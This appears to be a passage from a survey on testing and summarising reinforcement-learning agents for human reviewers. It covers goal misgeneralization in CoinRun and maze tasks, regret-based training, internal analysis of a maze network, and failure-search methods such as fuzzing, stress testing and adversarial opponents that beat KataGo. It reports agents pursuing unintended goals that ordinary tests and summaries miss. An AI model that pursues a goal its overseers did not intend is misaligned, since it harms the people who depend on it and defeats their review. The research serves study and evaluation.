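The runs also have to come from the same mix of situations that the robot will face later. Suppose the floor is wet in 1% of runs in the building where the developers record the robot, and the robot drops its parcel in 10% of those wet runs. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%. In a building where the floor is wet in 30% of runs, the same policy fails 3% of the time. Fifty runs in the first building also have a 61% chance of including no wet floor. If the developers use a simulator without wet floors, they will learn no more about this danger from a million runs than from 50.

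### Failures that the summary leaves out

Suppose one of the 50 recordings includes the accident. A selection rule based on Q-values can easily miss it, because the robot's Q-values are the same on wet and dry floors. HIGHLIGHTS gives carrying a parcel on a full battery a score of 28 on either floor. If each run includes one such delivery and the summary has room for five clips, the first five deliveries will fill it, and later ones can't displace them because they have the same score. The accident then has a 10% chance of being in the summary, the same as if five deliveries were picked at random.

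HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might not help either, because the most similar state already in the summary is probably a delivery on a dry floor with the same score. A rule that picked the runs with the lowest reward would catch this accident, since a dropped parcel earns no reward. It would still miss any damage that doesn't affect the reward, such as a scratched door.

### Failures that viewers do not recognise

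The robot won't slide every time it crosses a wet floor. If the summary shows a crossing that went well, the clip looks like any other successful delivery, and a viewer may not notice that the floor is wet. If the summary shows the robot sliding, the viewer may blame a bump in the floor or dismiss the slide as a one-off.

People can misidentify an agent's goal even when that goal is to fail. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people watched videos of the Ms. Pac-Man agent that had to lose a life and identified its goal in only 45 of 100 answers. In 28 answers they thought it was pursuing energy pills and ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. A summary with several clips might have helped more people identify the goal.

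### When examples cannot separate two goals

A viewer can also draw the wrong conclusion about an agent's goal from recordings that contain no failures at all. Suppose that in every recording, the person waiting for the parcel sits at the end of a corridor. The robot's reward might have a weight w₁ for reaching the recipient and a weight w₂ for reaching the end of the corridor. Whatever route the robot takes, both features have the same expected total μ, so their contribution to the Q-value is

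w₁μ + w₂μ = (w₁ + w₂)μ

The robot's choices therefore depend only on the sum of the two weights, so a robot with weights 1 and 0 behaves exactly like one with weights 0 and 1. But if the recipient moves to a desk halfway down the corridor, the first robot will stop there and the second will drive past.

No summary drawn from the original recordings can separate these goals, however many clips it contains. Even a machine-teaching program that knows the true weights can't tell them apart, because both rewards belong to the same behavioural equivalence class in these corridors. This holds only if the features coincide both on the routes the robot took and on those it rejected. If the robot could have reached the end of the corridor without reaching the recipient, its choice not to do so would be evidence about its goal.

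Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connect this problem to a known result in inverse reinforcement learning, that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons for this. Some rewards are equivalent everywhere, as when one is double the other, and confusing them does no harm. Others would lead to different behaviour, but only in situations the observer hasn't seen.

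An agent's behaviour in ordinary situations often reveals little about its goal. Huang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on an empty motorway will stay in its lane at the speed limit no matter how it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars.

Examples can mislead even when two features don't coincide perfectly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, as if she enjoyed paying more and flying at night. The last two columns of the table show each flight's score under the two sets of weights.

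| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Alice's weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, booked | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, booked | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight that Alice booked each time, because each trip had only one non-stop flight. Suppose the next trip offers two non-stop flights, a day flight for 4 and a night flight for 9. Alice would prefer the day flight (−4 against −12), but the assistant will book the night flight (11 against 4). Someone who checked only its answers for the first two trips would have found nothing wrong.

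### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, also happens in trained neural networks. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still coped well with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

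Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that did nothing but move right and sometimes jump collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins by accident. Shah and colleagues found further evidence of this when they made the coin invisible and their agent's score hardly changed.

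These comparisons matter because a score of 59% doesn't look like a complete failure. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as goal-directed behaviour that earns a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't formally define "low".

A summary of the agent's play in training levels would probably show it jumping over lava, dodging monsters and reaching coins. A separate network, the critic, estimated the value of each state, but its estimates would not have revealed the agent's goal either. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images and found that it was highest at the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent was heading for the wall at the end. But when they let it pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, even though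 the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An abstract policy graph that grouped this agent's states by value would therefore rely on estimates that don't match the agent's goal.

Other experiments produced different kinds of wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues ran the first three in this table, and Shah and colleagues reported the last two.

| Task | Situation in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
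|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Only a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89%) |
| Use keys to open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it didn't need |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Runs of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Runs of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
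| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that knew the order | A partner that used a wrong order | Followed the partner |

In the apple task, the only change was a longer run. A summary of 25-step runs would show an agent sensibly collecting shields while monsters chased it. In the sphere task, the agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information to notice that its partner was wrong. It followed the partner anyway and did far worse than a random policy. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce wrong goals, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

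### Which goal an agent learns

If several goals fit the training data, something else determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are easier to learn, either because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent rewards. For example, the agent got no direct reward for collecting keys, but it came across them more often than it opened chests.

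Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

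Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze experiment had preferred the yellow gem to the line, so no simple rule predicts which feature an agent will favour. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second one, even if the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's other feature.

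Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. An auditor could learn something from such a model that clips of the finished agent can't show, but so far theirs covers only simple mazes and objects.

### Training that separates the goals

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if some training levels reward different behavior under the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen when such levels are rare. Suppose the return in each level is between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ in only 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 of return on average, so training that ends slightly short of the best policy may produce such an agent.

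In their experiments, agents that trained on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals in two tasks, and about 1% in a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried training based on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

G(π, level) = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

The maximum is over all policies π′. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it will see more of those levels.

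An ideal version of this training provably prevents goal misgeneralization, and real versions helped in most cases. When the goal was to find cheese that was usually in a corner, they needed only 1% of levels to separate the goals, instead of 10%. The strongest version was given the best possible return in each level, and it worked in every task, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But in the keys task, a version that had to estimate the best return did worse than ordinary training. The method requires a correct reward in the levels that separate the goals, and some way to find or create those levels.

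Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to resolve the ambiguity. Their agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards. Their algorithm used these levels and the agent's training data to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then choose between two images, each showing success under one of the rewards. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards without asking anyone collected 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

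A person could easily answer this question because the images came from levels where the goals differed. In the original levels, both images would have shown the character at both the coin and the end of the level.

### Odd critical states as a warning sign

Huang and colleagues suspect that senseless critical states are a sign of trouble in unfamiliar situations. If they are right, summaries of ordinary situations might still contain indirect clues to such trouble. For example, the car that treats an empty crosswalk as critical may be responding to road markings instead of people, and so might not stop for someone who crosses elsewhere.

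But an agent with the wrong goal can have sensible critical states. In CoinRun, jumping over lava is critical whether the agent is trying to reach the coin or the end of the level. The wrong goal shows up in the critical states only if it changes the agent's preferences in ordinary situations. Viewers also have to notice it, and the Pong results suggest they may not. Testing the conjecture properly would require people to judge the critical states of many policies before researchers changed the environment. If the conjecture is right, the policies that people found odd should fail more often than the others after the change.

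### Recording the agent in varied environments

More varied training environments are a more direct solution. Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the CoinRun agent by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The cheese maze agent, however, kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze.

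The same idea applies to summaries of an agent that has already learned the wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues measured a 59% success rate on levels with moved coins, which gives the agent only about a 0.5% chance of collecting the coin in all of ten such levels. Ten of these levels could therefore expose a fault that would not show up in thousands of ordinary ones, as long as the summary includes a level where the agent missed the coin.

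This solution works only if someone thinks to move the coin. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed during training and that designers may not think to vary them. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It always booked restaurants, as she wanted then, and it might keep booking them during the pandemic, when she would rather meet by video call. An auditor who varied only the restaurants, friends and times would miss this problem.

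### Looking at a graph or inside the network

A policy graph could help identify an agent's goal if its data included situations where the possible goals lead to different actions. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "the coin is to the right" and "the end of the level is to the right" are always true together, so a graph using either label would predict the agent's actions equally well. The builder has to record levels where the coin has been moved before the graph can show which label is right.

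Analyzing the network itself may reveal more. Langosco and colleagues mapped what influenced the CoinRun critic, and the maps highlighted the wall at the end at least as much as the coin, even in training levels. This was a useful hint, but they note that the coin could still have mattered.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) first studied how a cheese-seeking agent behaved in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with the cheese near that corner. Three measures of distance predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach it. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, so it didn't have one fixed wrong goal.

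Mini and colleagues then looked at 128 channels, or groups of neurons, about halfway through the network and found 11 that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred action at the decisive junction changed in 40% of cases. Replacing it with activity from a maze where the cheese was in the same place changed the action in only 11%. They could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by altering a single number out of 32,768.

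This is strong evidence that the network represented the cheese, which would have been hard to tell from runs where the agent ignored it. However, moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues also knew from the start that the cheese and the corner were the likely goals. Internal analysis could replace tests in varied environments only if it could find goals nobody had thought of and predict which of them the agent would pursue in a new situation.

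## Searching for scenarios that expose failures to human reviewers

Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed a wrong goal that had not shown up in ordinary levels, but someone had to think of moving it. A search program can try thousands of changes and keep those that make the agent fail. People still decide what the program may vary, but they don't have to guess which changes will make the agent fail.

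Ordinary testing samples situations with the same probability that an agent meets them in ordinary use, so it seldom includes rare ones. A search targets situations where the agent is likely to fail, however rare they are.

A bad outcome counts as a failure only if some agent could have done better. The delivery robot has failed if it drops a parcel on a wet floor that a slower robot could cross. But if the recipient is behind a locked door, the task is impossible, and reviewers learn nothing about the policy from a missed delivery. A surprise is behaviour the reviewer did not expect, whether or not it is a failure. For example, the robot might reverse down a whole corridor and still deliver on time, which would show the reviewer that their mental model of the robot was wrong.

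### Worst-case mazes

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigate 3D mazes about as well as people do on average. They searched for maze layouts that would minimise an agent's expected reward. This kind of search needs only the agent's results. A program tests the agent in some mazes, alters the ones where it did worst, and tests it again.

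*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that failed to find the goal even in some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produces mazes with such high failure rates, and the agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls. The simpler mazes are more useful to a reviewer, who can see at a glance that the task was easy. Other agents, including some with very different networks, also failed in the same mazes, so the cause is probably not specific to one network.

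### Predicting where the agent will fail

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A program can't learn to predict falls from so few examples. They therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often:

1. During training, record each episode's starting position, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
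2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage.
3. Draw many ordinary starting positions and pick the one with the highest predicted risk for the finished agent.
4. Run the agent from there, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it fails.

The table shows the typical cost of finding one failure. The episode counts are medians over five agents.

| Agent | Random testing | Guided testing | Time to train the predictor |
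|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) | 5 minutes |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) | 70 minutes |

Guided tests contain too many failures to give the agent's ordinary failure rate directly, but a correction called importance sampling can recover it. If the tester draws situations from a different distribution Q, and Cₜ is 1 when test t ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

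p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(xₜ) / Q(xₜ)] Cₜ

In the earlier example, the delivery robot meets wet floors in 1% of its runs and drops its parcel in 10% of those. If a tester makes the floor wet in half of 1,000 runs, the robot will drop about 50 parcels. Each drop counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, so the total is about one failure in 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate of 0.1%. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 guided episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 random ones.

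The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may steer tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. The search also picks only from situations the simulator already produces.

### The most likely path to a failure

That search controls only how an episode starts. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, originally for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to control what happens along the way as well. A second learning program chooses disturbances at each step, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the failure with the highest

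Σ log p(disturbance)

The delivery robot might drop its parcel after one event with a probability of 0.01, or after two independent events with a probability of 0.05 each. The program ranks the single event higher because 0.01 is more than 0.05² = 0.0025, so a reviewer sees the more plausible accident first. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the probabilities that the designers assign to the disturbances.

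### Fuzzing and its disputed gains

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies it to agents by altering only the starting state. It keeps an altered state for further changes if that state lowers the agent's reward or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. It also favours states where a small change has a large effect on the reward.

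One reason to alter the starting state is that good agents recover quickly from isolated mistakes. When the researchers forced a simulated car to steer hard left or right in one frame out of 100, it never crashed in 1,000 runs, and when they did so in half of the frames, it crashed in only 11.5% of runs. By changing only the starting state, MDPFuzz found 164 collisions. Across five models, including driving and aircraft systems, it found 598 sequences that ended in a crash or similar failure.

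In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored the final state of each episode instead of the first, so later tests could begin where an episode had already ended. They rewrote the method and gave each version 5,000 tests in seven tasks. Fuzzing beat random testing in six of them, but a simpler version that did not reward unfamiliar sequences always found at least as many failures as the full one.

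### Starting from the edge of danger

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for situations that are dangerous but not hopeless. They call a state bad if every policy leads from it to an unsafe outcome, and a boundary state if it is not bad itself but one action could lead to a bad state. They tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. as follows:

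1. A search program tries actions in the game and backtracks whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level.
2. It marks the points on its successful route from which it had to backtrack. These are boundary states.
3. The testers replay the route up to a boundary state, or to a point slightly before or after it, and hand control to the agent.
4. They repeat each test, because chance affects the result, and record how often the agent dies.

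The search found a way through from each of these points, so escape was possible. However, the program must repeat actions in games that involve chance. If the rarest outcome of an action has a probability of 0.1, the program needs 22 attempts to see it with 90% confidence. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the search can require a lot of computation in difficult tasks and may not find any boundary states.

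### Generated situations

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, create new images of situations instead of searching for starting states. They train a generator g on 10,000 frames of the agent's play, so that it turns a list of numbers z into a realistic frame. They then adjust z to minimise

T(Q(g(z))) + αR(z)

Here T expresses what the reviewer wants to see, and R keeps the frame close to ordinary ones. For example, to find situations where even the agent's best action has a low estimated return, T can be the Q-value of that action.

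In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers asked for frames in which the agent placed a high value on a particular action. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. Going up for air is the only sensible action there, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. They watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

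Researchers trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully, then generated images of situations where the car's predicted reward was low. The images showed traffic lights and other cars, but none showed a person about to be hit. When they added pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, the car ran them over.

Unusually, a method based on the agent's own values revealed a danger the agent had not learned. It worked because the researchers knew that pedestrians should have appeared. A reviewer who knew less about the task might not notice they were missing, and their absence from 16 images could also come from the generator. The frames are also imperfect copies of the game. In Q*bert, the agent's average score fell from 64 to 31 when it had to play from reconstructed frames. Any suspected flaw therefore needs a test in the real environment, which the researchers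 ran in both cases.

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

In two-player games, the search program can be the opponent. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Adam Gleave described training opponents against simulated robots. The robots failed in surprising ways, even though the opponents could only make ordinary moves and the robots had learned by playing against copies of themselves, which should have made them hard to beat.

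Wang, Gleave and colleagues did the same in 2022 with the Go program KataGo. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although it played ordinary Go badly. The opponent's best-known strategy is to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger in time to save the stones. The strategy also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to use it to win without a computer's help.

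Reviewers could have watched thousands of KataGo's ordinary games without seeing this weakness. Once the search exposed it, people could understand it well enough to reproduce it, which is stronger evidence of understanding than most user studies provide.

The weakness was also hard to remove. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same strategy. Correcting the failures a search finds doesn't necessarily fix the underlying fault.

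### Letting people direct the search

Automatic searches need a definition of failure, such as a crash or a low reward, but a person can recognise problems that nobody has defined. ASQ-IT, which retrieves clips matching a user's description, relies on this ability. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) explains that the system turns the user's request into an automaton, which reads recorded runs step by step and detects matches.

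Amitai and colleagues tested whether people with no knowledge of AI could use these requests. Participants matched requests to videos and written descriptions of behaviour, and the researchers report that participants could understand and write the requests. ASQ-IT also seemed to help some users find a planted fault in the debugging study described earlier. But ASQ-IT searches existing recordings, so it can't show what the agent would do in a situation the agent has never encountered.

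*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) lets people search an agent's predictions for errors. The agent plays the StarCraft II game used in the after-action review studies and plans by predicting future states. Users write rules that its predictions should never break, such as "a base cannot regain health". In one game the agent lost, its developers found that 26,540 of 103,520 predictions broke this rule for one of the enemy's bases. The same agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents.

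Seven graduate students who were new to the game then wrote 126 rules after half an hour of instruction. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that should usually hold, and 16 were wrong. The study had no comparison group, but it shows that people can quickly turn knowledge of a task into automatic checks. The method works only for agents that plan with states people can read.

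In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost and colleagues (2022) guided the agent into unfamiliar states and recorded what it did from there. They compared these clips with clips of random and critical states. In both tasks, only their method showed the agent in the room where it would start in the test.

Even so, people who saw these clips did not predict the agent well. They identified its behaviour 36.38% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This was significantly better than with the other two kinds of clip, with which people scored below chance. The type of clip made no significant difference in a second task, where people evaluated policies.

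### Blind spots

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study errors that arise because an agent can't perceive a difference that matters. If the delivery robot has no sensor for wet floors, it represents a wet corridor and a dry one as the same state. An oracle (a reliable source of feedback, such as an expert) judges the robot's actions, and a program learns from these judgments to predict which other states contain blind spots.

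The feedback is confusing because the oracle sees more than the robot does. Suppose the oracle approves the robot's speed in nine dry corridors and objects to it in one wet corridor. To the robot, all ten corridors are the same state, so the labels conflict, and a majority vote would hide the problem. The program therefore has to combine conflicting labels and estimate how likely each state is to be a blind spot, with few examples of blind spots to learn from. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the type of feedback affects which blind spots the program discovers.

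*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) infers an agent's blind spots from its behaviour. In a simulated grid world, the method identified that an agent could not distinguish red from green and probably assumed the colour was green. When the agent acted randomly 30% of the time, a version of the method that did not allow for random mistakes inferred extra blind spots. A human reviewer could also mistake an agent's random errors for blind spots.

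### What a reviewer needs besides the clip

A clip of a failure doesn't show how often the failure will happen. Importance sampling can estimate the overall failure rate, and adaptive stress testing can rank accidents by probability. Both methods depend on knowing how often each situation occurs in deployment.

Reviewers also need to know whether the agent could have succeeded. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure only if a second, more reliable policy succeeds in the same situation. This removes impossible tasks, but also failures that the two policies share. Ruderman and colleagues found simple mazes that several different agents failed to solve, so the check could discard some of the most important failures.

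Finally, 100 clips may all show the same fault. Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzing methods and random testing for 12 hours each, then grouped similar crashes into clusters. The table shows averages over five runs of testing an agent in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. For MDPFuzz, they used the version updated after the replication study.

| Method | Crashes found | Clusters of crash behaviour |
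|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 157 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of crash. G-Model uses an image-generation technique to create test situations, and the 188 crashes it found would probably be more informative to a human reviewer. Results varied widely between attempts, and no method found the most diverse crashes in every task. The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting states, which is a reason to combine them.

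The clusters can correspond to different causes. In a task with a two-legged robot, one cluster contained forward falls after an unstable step at low speed, and another contained backward falls. A reviewer could watch one clip from each cluster and see how many others the cluster contains. However, the clusters depend on how the program measures similarity, so a single cluster may contain failures with different causes.

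### Does a reel of failures make a good agent look bad?

The humanoid tested by Uesato and colleagues fell once in about 110,000 episodes, but a reel of ten failures would show it falling in every clip. People may find it hard to discount such clips. In the Pong study by Huang and colleagues, a single visibly wrong action sharply reduced people's trust. Someone could therefore reject an excellent agent for a worse one whose failures nobody had looked for.

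One remedy is to show the failure rate and some successes in similar situations beside the clips. The successes also help reviewers work out what causes the failure, as ASQ-IT's users did. But Uesato et al. and Kang et al. tested their methods without human reviewers, so their results don't show whether people would give a number like "one in 110,000" enough weight after watching ten falls.

People can also compare agents by searching equally hard for failures in each one. In a test of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed under random testing, so those results gave no reason to prefer one of the 36 over another. Guided testing exposed the weaker versions, and the version chosen this way was more than three times as reliable.

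The objection is weakest when someone else can choose the situation the agent faces. KataGo's weakness hardly ever mattered in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows about it can trigger it in almost every game, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is little reassurance.

A search that finds no failures can also mislead people. Kohli and colleagues warn that testing against a weak adversary gives a false sense of security. Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting position that had caused one of the humanoid agents to fall in training. The finished agent did not fall from any of them, but it could still fall from other positions. A report that a search found no failures therefore needs to include what the search program was allowed to vary, how many situations it tried, and whether it could find known faults in other agents.
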